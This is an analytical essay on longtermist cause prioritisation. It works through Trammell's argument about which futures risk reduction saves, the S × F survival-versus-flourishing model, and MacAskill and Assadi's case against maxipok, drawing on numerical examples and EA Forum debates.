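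Another reader argued that human behaviour depends heavily on circumstances and culture. If someone was about to start a nuclear war, that is evidence of people's tendencies now, but people may find ways to make themselves less violent within decades, and could change far more over centuries. The reader compared giving too much weight to Trammell's argument to leaving a gun with a child, on the grounds that any accident would only show that the child was always going to be reckless. Trammell accepted this as a good reason not to put much weight on his war example, but maintained that the value of the saved future could still depend on the catastrophe in other ways, for instance through what people learn from it about technology. The reader thought that most of these would also depend on human psychology, which people can change.

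To account for this objection, suppose there is an even chance that the quality of the distant future does not depend on how people run the world today. The well-run world's future is then worth 14.5 per cent and the badly-run world's 5.5 per cent, and the average future saved by a proportional cut is again worth about 6 per cent. If this assumption and the one about accidents both hold, that average rises to about 8 per cent, and preventing a war is worth only a fifth less than preventing an equally likely asteroid impact.

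A world that would have gone to war this decade may still be dangerous in the next, even if people behave differently in a thousand years. The objection that behaviour can change therefore weakens the link between present risk and the quality of the distant future more than it weakens the link between present and near-future risk.

### Whether the estimates can guide action

One reader saw little need to ask which world gets saved, because general considerations mostly settle the value of the long-run future. For example, people usually seek what makes them happy, and there is no strong reason to think that pain is easier to create than pleasure. Trammell agreed that a full analysis might support this view, but thought someone should do the analysis first. Even if the reader is right, these considerations show only that most futures are good, while the discount depends on whether some futures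 are much better than others.

Gloor made a more practical objection. He often uses Trammell's reasoning when comparing projects, but isn't sure it has ever led him to a useful conclusion, because the effects of new technologies are so hard to predict. Another commenter doubted that more than a few days of study would be worthwhile, since researchers would soon face questions such as what a world that had narrowly avoided an AI disaster would look like.

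They are right that nobody can estimate these conditional values well. But leaving them out amounts to assuming that the futures a programme saves are exactly average. For deliberate war, some discount seems more reasonable than none, but the fivefold discount comes from worlds that MacAskill and Trammell invented to illustrate the point. A funder might reasonably use a small discount to choose between two programmes that otherwise look equally good, and ignore it when one programme removes many times more risk than the other.

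The discount hardly matters when comparing asteroids with nuclear war. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the existential risk over the next century at about one in a million from asteroids and comets, and about one in a thousand from nuclear war. Even with the full discount, eliminating the asteroid risk would be worth no more than removing about 0.5 per cent of the risk from nuclear war.

### One's own choice as evidence

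Trammell also asks whether people should treat their own decision to reduce existential risk as evidence about the future. Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they would cause, while evidential decision theory ranks them by how good the outcome would probably be, given that one takes them. Their rankings can differ when an action is evidence of something it does not cause.

In reply to a commenter, Trammell described a case of this kind. Someone might think that saving the world would do more harm than good, but also that her attempt to save it is evidence that the future will be good. Evidential decision theory could then recommend the attempt, while causal decision theory would not. Another commenter asked why our decision to restrain malicious people isn't evidence that others will restrain them in the future. Trammell didn't take a side because he feared starting a long debate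 about decision theory.

His main argument does not depend on the answer. The formula uses the probability of each kind of world before the choice and how much the intervention would reduce the risk there. A causal decision theorist can accept the whole argument, including the 95 per cent figure, which comes from learning that the intervention prevented a catastrophe rather than from learning that someone chose to intervene.

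If one's own choice counts as evidence of how well-run the world is, that evidence can easily change the expected value of the future by more than the intervention itself does. Suppose people in 60 per cent of well-run worlds and 40 per cent of badly-run ones would fund the programme that removes 5 per cent of the risk. The expected value of the future is then 11.4 per cent of the best possible given that they fund it and 7.8 per cent given that they don't. The difference of 3.6 percentage points is about 190 times the 0.019 points that the programme causes. Under evidential decision theory, people should therefore fund the programme even if it slightly raised the risk.

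Deciding to fund such a programme could also be evidence of a badly run world, if people usually fund one only when they see that war is close. Evidential decision theory could then imply that they should not fund a programme that would certainly help. An evidential decision theorist can reply that the funder has usually seen the danger before she decides, so she learns little new from her own decision. In that case, evidential and causal decision theory have nearly the same practical implications.

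## An 80 per cent chance of survival and a future worth 10 per cent of the best

MacAskill and Trammell's well-run and badly-run worlds come from Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures*, a supplement about a different choice, between making survival more likely and improving the future if humanity survives. They reduce this choice to two numbers. S is the probability that humanity gets through this century without an existential catastrophe. F, which they call Flourishing, is the expected value of the future if humanity survives, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. They argue that the value of the long-term future is roughly S × F, and that raising F deserves about as much priority as raising S.

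### How the model gets down to two numbers

The derivation starts with what might happen this century:

V = S × (value if humanity survives) + (1 − S) × (value if it does not)

MacAskill and Trammell measure value by the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the universe, so the extinction of all such life is worth zero. Humanity counts as failing to survive if, by 2100, something has locked in a future worth nothing, so the second half of the sum is also zero.

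They next split the first half by what happens after 2100. Let L be the chance of surviving the later centuries, given survival of this one, and let X be the value of a future that ends in one of them. F is the value if humanity survives throughout, so

V = S × L × F + S × (1 − L) × X

Surviving the later centuries means lasting for about a billion years. If almost all expected value lies in the far future, X is negligible and they can drop it. That leaves S × L × F, which is the two-stage formula with L in place of s₂. Finally, they assume that L is the same whatever people do now. Every option's value is then multiplied by the same L, so they can divide it out without changing the ranking, which leaves S × F.

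Dropping X is a mistake if later risk stays high. At a constant risk of 20 per cent per century, humanity has practically no chance of lasting a billion years. Surviving this century is still worth five centuries in Thorstad's Simple Model, but nearly all of that value is in X, which MacAskill and Trammell drop. Their model therefore suits only someone who thinks lasting safety is a real possibility.

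The assumption about L matters too. Suppose S is 80 per cent, L is 50 per cent and F is 10 per cent. Raising S by one point makes the future 1.25 per cent more valuable, while raising F by one point makes it 10 per cent more valuable. But if the programme that raises S also adds a little over four points to L, for instance by building institutions that can handle later dangers, it is as good as the programme that raises F. If the programme that raises F also takes about four and a half points off L, it adds no value.

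Work aimed at L, such as achieving lasting safety sooner, counts as neither S nor F in the model. With the same numbers, eliminating all later risk would be worth four times as much as eliminating this century's risk.

### The illustrative case

In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) supposes that S is 80 per cent and F is 10 per cent, which is close to his own view. He thinks F is low because the best futures are a narrow target that people will probably miss. The expected value of the future is then 0.8 × 0.1, or 8 per cent of the best.

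Eliminating the risk of catastrophe would raise the expected value of the future from 8 to 10 per cent of the best possible, a gain of 2 points. Making every surviving future as good as the best would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising F, the value of the future if we survive, from 10 to 12.5 per cent would add as much expected value as eliminating the risk.

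Smaller improvements follow the same formula. One percentage point on S adds 0.01 × F and one on F adds 0.01 × S, so the ratio is S/F, or 8. If we instead remove a fraction f of each shortfall from 100 per cent, the gains are f × (1 − S) × F and f × (1 − F) × S. The ratio is

[S/(1 − S)] ÷ [F/(1 − F)]

which is 4 ÷ (1/9) = 36, whatever the fraction. The table gives the gains for other values, as a percentage of the best feasible future.

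| S | F | One point on S | One point on F | Ratio | 1% of the shortfall in S | 1% of the shortfall in F | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.65 | 1.3 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 0.1 | 0.8 | 8 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.05 | 0.95 | 19 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 | 0.99 | 99 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 9 |
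| 10% | 10% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1 |

MacAskill and Trammell use the first, third and fourth rows. For the fourth, the gains in their table of proportional changes are a hundred times larger than the gains here, because their table shows the effect of removing the whole shortfall instead of 1 per cent of it. Their ratio of 9,801 is correct.

The last two rows are for people who think the risk is much higher. Greg Colbourn, a donor who campaigns for a moratorium on advanced AI, took part in Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written discussion on the EA Forum. He puts the chance that misaligned superintelligent AI will destroy all life on Earth this century without a moratorium at about 90 per cent. If F is 10 per cent, the two problems are equally large. Even at a 50 per cent risk, the shortfall in F is nine times as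 large a problem as the risk. People who think the risk is very high may still have a reason to work on S first, but only if the risk is urgent or easier to reduce.

MacAskill and Trammell lean towards the higher ratios and, allowing for uncertainty, settle on a scale of about 100 to 1. A footnote in Forethought's collected series adds that the expected ratio may be larger than one's median estimate, since the extreme ratios are so large. But a funder should compare expected gains, and averaging the ratios can be a very misleading way to do that. Suppose someone gives equal credence to the first, third and fourth rows. The proportional ratios average about 3,400, but removing 1 per cent of the shortfall in F is worth only about 12 times as much, on average, as removing 1 per cent of the shortfall in S. The first row dominates the average gain from work on S because it's the only one of the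 three where that work achieves much. The ratio of expected gains reaches 100 only if the first row gets no more than about 5 per cent credence.

### What counts as survival

So far, failing to survive has meant a future worth exactly zero. MacAskill and Trammell point out that hardly any catastrophe would have this result. An AI system that took over from humanity would probably create something of slight value or disvalue, so under this definition most existing work on existential risk would count as work on F. They therefore count any future within 0.1 percentage points of zero as a failure to survive. Preventing a typical AI takeover, in which nearly all value is lost, then counts as work on S. This definition also matches the ordinary use of "existential catastrophe" and the aim of maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb that we should maximise the probability of avoiding one.

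The cut-off is arbitrary, and moving a future across it can change the ratio greatly. Suppose that half of the 20 per cent risk in MacAskill's example comes from AI takeovers that leave a future worth 0.2 per cent of the best. Counting these as survival raises S to 90 per cent and lowers F to 8.9 per cent. The ratio of the two shortfalls rises from 36 to 92, although the value of the future as a whole barely changes. MacAskill and Trammell admit that it is unintuitive for some takeovers and coups to count against S and others against F. They considered dividing futures by whether humans control them, but found that distinction too blurry.

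Alien civilisations complicate the definition further. If a worthless AI spread through space and displaced aliens who would have used the resources well, its effect on the universe would be very bad instead of close to zero, and preventing it would count as work on F. MacAskill and Trammell avoid this by setting zero at the value of a takeover by an AI that has no feelings and pursues a worthless goal.

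The upper end of the scale is also a choice. A best feasible future is defined as one at the 99.99th percentile of a person's probability distribution over how well things could go. "Solving" the problem of F would therefore mean guaranteeing an outcome so good that it now has only about a one in ten thousand chance. If we chose a benchmark half as valuable, F would be 20 per cent and the ratio would fall from 36 to 16, but no policy would become better or worse.

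The EA Forum used another definition of extinction in its *Existential Choices Debate Week* of 17–23 March 2025. Participants debated whether an extra person or dollar does more good by reducing the chance of "our" extinction or by increasing the value of futures where we survive. A footnote defined "our" as all Earth-originating intelligent life. In a note reproduced on the debate's page, MacAskill warned that this would confuse people. If AI kills every human and builds its own civilisation, intelligent life has survived, so most work on AI safety counts as improving the future. Under the S × F model, that work counts as raising the chance of survival.

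The probability of extinction in this sense is much lower. Fin Moorhouse, who co-wrote two essays in MacAskill's series, said in Tremlett's symposium that it was well below 1 per cent this century. MacAskill put the chance of passing a point of no return at perhaps 1 to 5 per cent, since *Homo sapiens* might die out along with most other mammals and a technological species might never evolve again. If the future is still worth 8 per cent of the best overall, these figures make the shortfall in F between about 200 and 1,100 times as large as the shortfall in S, though most of that increase comes from counting losses under F that were previously counted under S.

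Some voters ignored the footnote. William Kiely said in Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025), where voters explained their choices, that he ignored it because it completely changed the meaning of the question. Owen Cotton-Barratt followed the footnote and voted for improving the future, although he thought AI risk deserved the most attention. Tremlett considered counting a world of AI systems without consciousness as extinct, but Cotton-Barratt replied that people who disagree about what matters morally would then disagree about what counts as extinction.

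### From the size of a problem to the value of a dollar

Money spent on a problem 36 times as large as another can still do less good. If a million dollars would remove one ten-thousandth of the existential risk in MacAskill's example, the same amount spent on improving F would do equal good by removing one 360,000th of the shortfall in F. The S × F model does not cover whether that is achievable.

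MacAskill and Trammell therefore combine scale with neglectedness, which is how little money and work a problem already gets, and tractability, which is how much progress a given proportional increase in effort would make. They guess that F is 10 to 100 times more neglected than S and 10 to 100 times less tractable, and say that the two roughly cancel out. Taken literally, these estimates and a scale of 100 to 1 make marginal work on F between 10 and 1,000 times better than marginal work on S. Yet they conclude only that it is at least "in the same ballpark". Their caution seems wise, because each estimate is a guess that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

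MacAskill and Trammell argue that making good futures better is more neglected than preventing catastrophe, because people have an interest in their own survival. The United States government values preventing one death at about $10 million in assessing policies. On that basis, Americans would pay over a trillion dollars to avoid a 0.1 per cent chance of a catastrophe that killed them all. MacAskill and Trammell do not expect anyone to spend that much, but they think people will act more on this interest as the dangers become clearer. Few people care in the same way about how anyone uses the resources of other solar systems. *The case for trying to make good futures better*, a forum post that supports their view, puts the number of people working specifically on near-best futures at about ten.

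Christopher Clay objected in the symposium that the official value of a life does not reflect public sentiment, since governments spend far more per life on air safety than on preventing disease. Tremlett added that officials designed that value for much smaller decisions. These are good objections to the trillion-dollar figure, but the argument requires only the weaker claim that people care more about staying alive than about the quality of the distant future. OllieBase, a voter in the discussion thread, raised the more serious problem that nearly every political movement is trying to steer humanity in a better direction. Derek Shiller replied that few of them take radical technological change seriously. Whether F is neglected therefore depends on the part in question, since millions of people defend democracy but hardly anyone works on how to divide up other solar systems.

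To argue that work on F is tractable, MacAskill relies mostly on precedent. Ten years ago, work on AI takeover and engineered pathogens also looked hopeless, and there was almost nowhere to work or donate. Research and new organisations changed that. But he describes a growth in opportunities to work on these risks, which doesn't mean the risks fell. Successful fields are also easier to remember than failed ones. MacAskill and Trammell concede that work on F may come too late, because new fields take years to develop and superintelligent AI might arrive first. They think such work looks more promising if artificial general intelligence is at least three years away.

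If F is 36 times larger in scale and thirty times more neglected, work on F is better unless it is more than about a thousand times less tractable.

### Whether anyone can improve the surviving futures

Several voters in the forum debate doubted that work on F is tractable enough to compete with preventing extinction. Buck thought improving good futures was probably more important but much less tractable, and Bella and Tremlett also gave low tractability as a main reason for prioritising extinction prevention. David Manheim (2025), in *...but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, made the fullest case for this view. He argues that we know the most likely causes of extinction and have some ways to reduce them, if only by not creating the danger ourselves, but that the futures in which humanity survives are too varied and complex to predict over centuries. The same intervention might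 do good in some of them and harm in others, and nobody knows how likely each is. He also sees little evidence that anyone has ever deliberately steered a civilisation for thousands of years.

Nick Laing agreed, but pointed to movements that had improved the future by changing laws and norms in their own time, such as the abolition of slavery and women's suffrage. Manheim accepted most of this, though he thought Laing overstated the role of protest. The examples show that people can change the quality of society for generations, but not that such changes last long enough to affect F, which is an average over something like a billion years.

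In the symposium, Andreas Mogensen, an Oxford philosopher, argued that extinction is permanent, and survival may be nearly permanent if humanity is in a time of perils, but changes in values and institutions are likely to fade unless something locks them in. MacAskill answered that lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction, because AI could enforce institutions indefinitely and settlers might be able to defend whole star systems against any attacker. Today's decisions about the rights of digital minds, for example, could influence what later gets locked in. Mogensen's instinct was that extinction is at least as likely as lock-in.

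In the model, an improvement in F adds almost nothing unless it lasts. With S at 80 per cent and F at 10 per cent, a one-point improvement in F needs a one in eight chance of lasting to be worth as much as a one-point improvement in S. Mogensen could be right about extinction and still accept a chance that high. He would be less likely to accept it for a law passed today, which would have to survive until lock-in and then influence what is locked in.

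Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, replied to Manheim that people might achieve permanence directly by building powerful AI agents whose goals are well understood and change only predictably. These agents could then determine the distant future. Shiller made the more general point that technology may help people design institutions that perpetuate themselves. Manheim answered that controlling such agents is the problem of AI alignment, which most people regard as preventing an existential catastrophe, and that powerful agents with simple goals would probably cause one. He is right that this route depends on solving alignment, but someone must also decide which goals to give an aligned system, and that decision could affect F even if S were 100 per cent.

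John also argued that anyone who thinks preventing extinction is highly valuable needs some view of what the survivors will do, and that some of this may be open to influence. Manheim denied that such a view is needed, since one can care about the next two or three centuries without any theory of the far future. His reply is a fair answer to the general claim, but it falls outside the S × F model, which assumes that almost all value lies much later.

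Another voter, lilly, doubted that preventing extinction is tractable, because it helps in the long term only if humanity also survives later, and she had seen few projects likely to achieve that. But as in the two-stage formula, later risk lowers the value of work on both S and F, so it favours neither.

### Projects that do both

The forum user jackva, in *jackva's quick takes*, thought the debate had little practical value because few interventions predictably help with only one of the two aims. Promoting democracy, for example, might both reduce the risk of war and make the future better. Another contributor thought projects that serve both aims were the most effective ways to improve the future.

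If so, the model is still useful for judging side effects. In MacAskill's example, adding a point to S is worth the same as adding an eighth of a point to F. A project that does both is therefore twice as good as one that only adds a point to S. A project that adds a point to S but takes an eighth of a point off F achieves almost nothing. Two programmes that reduce the risk of catastrophe equally could therefore differ greatly in value because of small effects on the kind of society that survives.

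Some voters thought humanity should first survive dangerous technologies and then improve the future. Robi Rahman, for example, expected the extinction risk from several such technologies to be highest soon after their invention. He acknowledged the main difficulty with this approach, which is that the arrival of superintelligent AI may settle the future's values at the same time as it creates the danger.

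Timing came up again in April 2026, when the EA Forum devoted a week to MacAskill's series. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, one reader argued for pausing AI development immediately, because many chances to improve the future exist only early in the transition to advanced AI. Another contributor thought a pause might be ten times as useful in two years, when AI could help with the research. The first reader replied that an early pause could make a later one easier to arrange, and that AI may be worse at philosophy and long-term strategy than at science or persuasion. If that is right, waiting for better AI would help least with the questions F depends on.

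A different objection concerned how to raise F. Moorhouse and MacAskill think people will probably miss the best futures, so a reader named Rafael asked why anyone should aim at them instead of steadily improving society from where it is now. Moorhouse answered that nobody should simply maximise the chance of a great future. One way to do that might be to concentrate power massively and hope that whoever holds it chooses well, which would probably do harm. He sees aiming at great futures as a rule of thumb for finding actions with high expected value, and hopes that it usually leads to the same actions as steady improvement.

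F is an average, so it cannot settle this disagreement. A future certain to be worth 10 per cent of the best has the same F as a one in ten chance of the best and a nine in ten chance of something nearly worthless. A plan that replaced that certainty with an 11 per cent chance of the best would raise F by one percentage point, and so count as eight times better than a one-point cut in existential risk. Moorhouse sympathises with people who think such a gamble would be wrong even if it maximised expected value.

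## A world government that prevents extinction but worsens the future

A policy that makes humanity more likely to survive can also make the future worse if humanity does survive. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi imagine that advanced bioweapons allow small terrorist groups to kill everyone. If the world's governments formed a strong world government, the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century would fall from 1 per cent to zero. But that government would reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, which would make the future 5 per cent less valuable at all later times.

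Let the value of a surviving future without the world government be 1. The expected value of the future is then 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it, so forming the government is a mistake. But anyone who follows maxipok should support forming it, because a 5 per cent loss is far too small to be an existential catastrophe.

### Existential impact and trajectory impact

MacAskill and Assadi split the value of an action into two parts. Let P₀ be the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe without the action, and K₀ the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. If the action changes these to P₁ and K₁, it adds

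(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

The part before the plus sign is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the probability of catastrophe. The rest is its trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe happens.

The world government has an existential impact of (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01 and a trajectory impact of 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05, for a total of −0.04. The split is partly a convention, since one could instead value the added chance of survival at the future's lower quality, 0.95. The two parts would then be +0.0095 and −0.0495, with the same total.

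A government that eliminates an extinction risk r and makes the future worse by a fraction g is worth forming only if r is greater than g. Here g is 5 per cent, so the break-even risk is also 5 per cent. This holds whether the surviving future would be worth 10 or 90 per cent of the best feasible one, because both effects are proportional to that value.

### Adding later risk

Suppose humanity has a 50 per cent chance of surviving the dangers of later centuries, with or without the government. The future is then worth 0.495 without the government and 0.475 with it. Both figures are half what they were, so the ranking stays the same.

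A world government might well change later risk, though. If it raised the chance of later survival from 50 to 60 per cent, the future would be worth 1 × 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57, compared with 0.495 without it. Raising that chance to just over 52 per cent would be enough to make up for the damage. If the government instead lowered it to 48 per cent, for example because one mistaken policy could harm the whole world, the future would be worth only 0.456.

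The original case also includes the reduction in risk for only one century, although the damage is permanent. Bioweapons would probably remain dangerous after the first century. If the 1 per cent risk returned every century and only the government could remove it, humanity would have a 95.1 per cent chance of surviving five centuries without the government and a 94.1 per cent chance of surviving six. The government would therefore be the better choice if the danger lasted at least six centuries, ignoring the value of those centuries themselves.

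### Bostrom's case for maxipok

In his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom argued that because the future could be so large, reducing existential risk matters more than speeding up technological progress. He concluded that utilitarians who are neutral about risk and care about total wellbeing should make it "priority number one, two, three and four". If the future would last a billion years, starting it ten million years sooner would add only about 1 per cent to its value, which is no more than the gain from reducing existential risk by one percentage point.

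Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, accepted that humanity's long-term potential is extremely important but denied that this favours reducing existential risk over other ways of affecting that potential. For example, a constitution that favours one group and is almost impossible to amend could make every later century slightly worse without being a catastrophe.

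Bostrom has said that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures are either very good or very bad, with little in between, and he has never claimed that his rule of thumb is always right. MacAskill and Assadi call this condition Dichotomy. In their precise version, the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the value of the universe is almost certain to fall in one of two clusters, one near zero and one very high, and nothing we do can move that difference outside the clusters. If Dichotomy holds, we can change the probability of catastrophe, and differences within each cluster are very small, then avoiding catastrophe is almost all that matters.

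When the risk of extinction is 1 per cent, maxipok is guaranteed to give the right answer only if surviving futures differ in value by no more than about 1 per cent. Suppose instead that every surviving future is worth between 90 and 100 per cent of the best, and that the world government would lower the average from 97 to 92 per cent. The future would stay in the upper cluster, but the government would still do more harm than good.

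Cotton-Barratt objects that MacAskill and Assadi attack a much stronger principle than the one Bostrom proposed. In their version, an action that achieves, say, 90 per cent of the greatest possible overall impact must achieve 88 per cent or more of the greatest possible existential impact, at least in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future. In comments listed in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, he argues that a heuristic can be useful even if it sometimes fails. To replace it, critics would need to show that people would do better by following a different rule, and he is right that one invented case cannot show this.

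He finds a weaker form of Dichotomy more plausible. He suggests that if people lock in something that predictably moves the future away from the best outcomes, the result will usually be less than 10 per cent as good as the future without it. Most harmful lock-ins would then be existential catastrophes, and anyone following maxipok would already try to prevent them.

If the world government has a 2 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny with almost no value, it adds two percentage points of existential risk and removes only one, so even a follower of maxipok should oppose it. A certain loss of 5 per cent of the future's value and a 5 per cent chance of losing all of it reduce expected value equally, but only the second counts as existential risk. Following maxipok is therefore a mistake when lasting harms are moderate and fairly certain.

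### Whether surviving civilisations would converge

Bostrom supports Dichotomy by suggesting that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best possible course. A civilisation good enough to achieve 1 per cent of the possible value might therefore end up achieving 90 per cent.

MacAskill and Assadi answer with the example of an immortal dictator who controls the whole world. He might learn what is morally good and not care, or he might avoid learning it to keep his aims from changing. Cultural evolution also wouldn't necessarily push every society towards the same end, since people who understood this process could agree to resist it.

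A better argument for convergence is that very rich people may spend most of their wealth on moral goals even if they care about those goals only slightly. Suppose a person's utility is ln(x) + 0.001y, where x is what she spends on herself and y is what she spends on moral goals, both in units of today's average income. Each extra unit she spends on herself adds less utility than the one before, and beyond x = 1,000 it adds less than a unit spent on moral goals. If she has a million units, she will therefore spend 99.9 per cent of them on moral goals. Future people may be rich enough for this to happen on a huge scale.

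However, some selfish desires also keep growing with wealth. A person may want to live as long as possible or to collect galaxies the way others collect stamps, and if many people want to be the richest, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. People may also have the wrong moral goals. MacAskill and Assadi give the example of building endless temples to a favourite god.

One reader of *Against Maxipok*, the EA Forum summary of the paper, argued that people who want to do whatever is right, rather than pursue a fixed goal such as helping chickens, should come to want similar futures if they share all their information, because they would agree about which moral theories are likely to be true. This argument relies on theorems about rational agreement. These usually assume that everyone starts with the same prior beliefs, but in ethics those may be exactly what people disagree about.

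In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) also doubt that people will converge. If there are objective moral truths, they may be too alien to motivate anyone. If there are none, people who start with different values are unlikely to end up with the same very specific ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill have more hope for partial convergence combined with trade. For instance, if most people care only about their own region of space, a minority who want to do good could trade their share of it for distant galaxies that nobody else wants. But trade also gives people a reason to make threats, and carrying out those threats could destroy more value than trade creates.

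### Whether value has an upper limit

Good futures would be easier to reach if there were a low limit on how good a future can be. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any time, all wonderfully happy and free, with hardly any suffering and with nature restored. Intuitively, nobody should trade this for a 0.1 per cent chance of an even better future and a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction.

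The intuition that we should refuse the gamble implies only that the better future is less than a thousand times as good as the utopia. For the utopia to be worth at least 90 per cent of the best future, we would also have to refuse a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of that future and a 10 per cent chance of extinction.

We can model a limit on value by letting the value of a future be f(W), where W is total wellbeing and f rises towards a maximum, as tanh does. The maximum must be low enough that most surviving futures come close to it, but high enough that the present world does not. If the present world were already close to the maximum, little would be at stake in the long-term future.

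If W covers the whole universe, it includes the wellbeing of any distant alien civilisations. MacAskill and Assadi argue that humanity can change such a large total only slightly, and that a curve is nearly straight over small changes, so we should act almost as if value had no limit. This holds for some functions, such as W/(1 + W), but not for tanh, which they give as an example. Suppose aliens already contribute 1,000 units of wellbeing and humanity increases its own contribution from one unit to two. Humanity's addition to total value almost doubles under the first function, but grows by only about 14 per cent under tanh. Even so, tanh does not support Dichotomy in practice, because the aliens would already have brought total value so close to its maximum that humanity could add almost nothing.

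A limit could instead apply only to the difference humanity makes. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) points out that this still leaves a choice about how to count harms. Suppose a civilisation has 1,000 units of resources and uses 999 for good and one for harm. If we apply tanh to the goods and the harms separately and then subtract, the result is about 1 − 0.76 = 0.24, so using a thousandth of the resources for harm removes about three quarters of the value. If we subtract the harms first and then apply tanh, the result is almost exactly 1. Only the second method makes great futures easy to reach, and Moorhouse and MacAskill find it implausible.

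MacAskill and Assadi also doubt that there is a limit to how bad a future can be, since it always seems possible to make a terrible one worse by adding suffering. So even if all good futures were about equally valuable, we could still do a lot of good by making bad ones less bad.

### How rare the best futures are

Moorhouse and MacAskill think even a common-sense utopia could lose most of its possible value without its inhabitants noticing. It might be far too small, treat digital minds as property, or give people everything they want when what matters is the quality of their experience. In a simple model, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, and a future at the 75th percentile is worth only 0.034. A future at the 99.9th percentile is worth 0.48,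 and only about 1.6 per cent of futures are at least half as good.

This model has no upper cluster, because futures become steadily rarer as they get better. It also explains how an otherwise excellent world government could do lasting damage. If it reduces one factor, such as diversity, by 5 per cent, the whole future becomes 5 per cent less valuable. But the results depend on the range of the factors. If a competent civilisation could keep every factor above 0.9, all its futures would be worth at least 0.59.

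Great futures might also be rare because the best use of resources, which MacAskill and Assadi call "valorium", is far better than the others. If ordinary good uses produce on average less than a thousandth as much value from the same resources, a future without valorium is nearly worthless by comparison. That would support Dichotomy, since a civilisation would either aim for valorium or achieve almost nothing.

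The evidence is limited. In one survey, more than half of respondents said that the most intense experience of their lives was at least twice as intense as the second most intense. But sensations of light, sound and weight grow only with the logarithm of the stimulus, which suggests a narrower range. In informal polls, most people also said they would refuse a 50 per cent risk of death in return for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, whereas Moorhouse and MacAskill think a very unequal distribution is likely. Their case that great futures are rare therefore somewhat supports one of the arguments for Dichotomy.

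Calling the other futures nearly worthless can also be misleading. According to a reply in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a future worth a hundred-thousandth as much as the best one might still be better than our own world with all its harm and pain removed.

### Divided resources and divided opinions

Dichotomy can fail even if valorium exists, because different groups may control different parts of space. If those who want to produce valorium control 30 per cent of the resources and everyone else uses theirs a thousandth as efficiently, the future is about 30 per cent as valuable as the best possible future. Increasing their share to 31 per cent raises that to about 31 per cent without changing existential risk. I think this is the strongest argument against Dichotomy, because it applies even if the best uses of resources are extremely good.

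The reader who defended convergence thought that a division among very many groups would have the opposite effect, because their differences would average out and leave most futures about equally good. If a thousand independent groups each had a 30 per cent chance of choosing valorium, the share choosing it would rarely be far from 30 per cent. But influencing all the groups before they separate could raise each one's chance to 31 per cent, and averaging would not remove that gain. The objection works only if the average is hard to influence, which a large number of groups does not guarantee.

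Another reader thought nearly all the value of the future depends on whether humanity goes through a comprehensive process of moral reflection, and on what share of its resources it then uses as the process recommends. On this view, if there is a 50 per cent chance of such a process and people would then use 40 per cent of resources as it recommends, the expected value of the future is roughly 20 per cent of that of the best possible future. Persuading people to use 50 per cent this way would add five percentage points.

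Few people can be certain whether Dichotomy is true. Suppose that if it is true, the world government does no lasting damage. If surviving futures are equally valuable whether or not Dichotomy is true, someone should support the government only if she is more than 80 per cent confident in Dichotomy. But if surviving futures would be ten times as valuable under Dichotomy, 29 per cent confidence is enough.

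In discussing such differences in stakes, MacAskill and Assadi accept that some ways of comparing moral theories give extra weight to the view that valorium is a thousand times better than ordinary good uses. The same methods would give still more weight to a view on which it is a hundred thousand times better, unless that view is at least a hundred times less likely. Adding ever more extreme views can leave the expected value of the best futures with no finite limit. This is a good reason to distrust these methods, but it does not show that the stakes are equal.

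### Whether the damage would last

Someone could reject Dichotomy and still defend maxipok by arguing that only existential catastrophes have lasting effects, since the effects of dictatorships, wars and changes in values may all fade over millions of years. MacAskill and Assadi reply that this would support a narrower rule of maximising the chance that a civilisation of human origin survives. A civilisation of AI systems would count as survival, as in the EA Forum's debate, so the rule would give no reason to work on AI alignment.

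They also rely on the possibility of lock-in this century, which MacAskill defended in Tremlett's symposium, and explain in more detail how lock-in could last. An AI system that enforced a constitution could make exact copies of itself, store them in many places and check later versions against the original. Anyone attacking a settled star system would have to travel light-years, and the defenders could put up clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attackers wanted. Shorter events can also matter if they lead to lock-in. A dictator who is secure for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and then acquire an AI system that keeps his regime in power permanently.

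The reader who raised the point about many groups doubted that AI would make values permanent. A system that kept learning might change its plans or reinterpret its goals. Stored copies of the goals would protect their wording better than their interpretation. If the system sometimes acted at random, it might also eventually let people escape its control.

Even a small chance of escaping the world government matters over a very long future. Suppose the government has a chance e of ending in any century, after which the future is as good as it would have been without it. If the later risk of extinction is r per century, the government lasts for about r/(r + e) of the expected future. The table assumes that e is 0.1 per cent.

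| Later risk per century | Share of the expected future under the government | Value with the government | Value without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 0.955 | 0.99 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.975 | 0.99 |
| 0.01% | 9% | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| 0.001% | 1% | 0.9995 | 0.99 |

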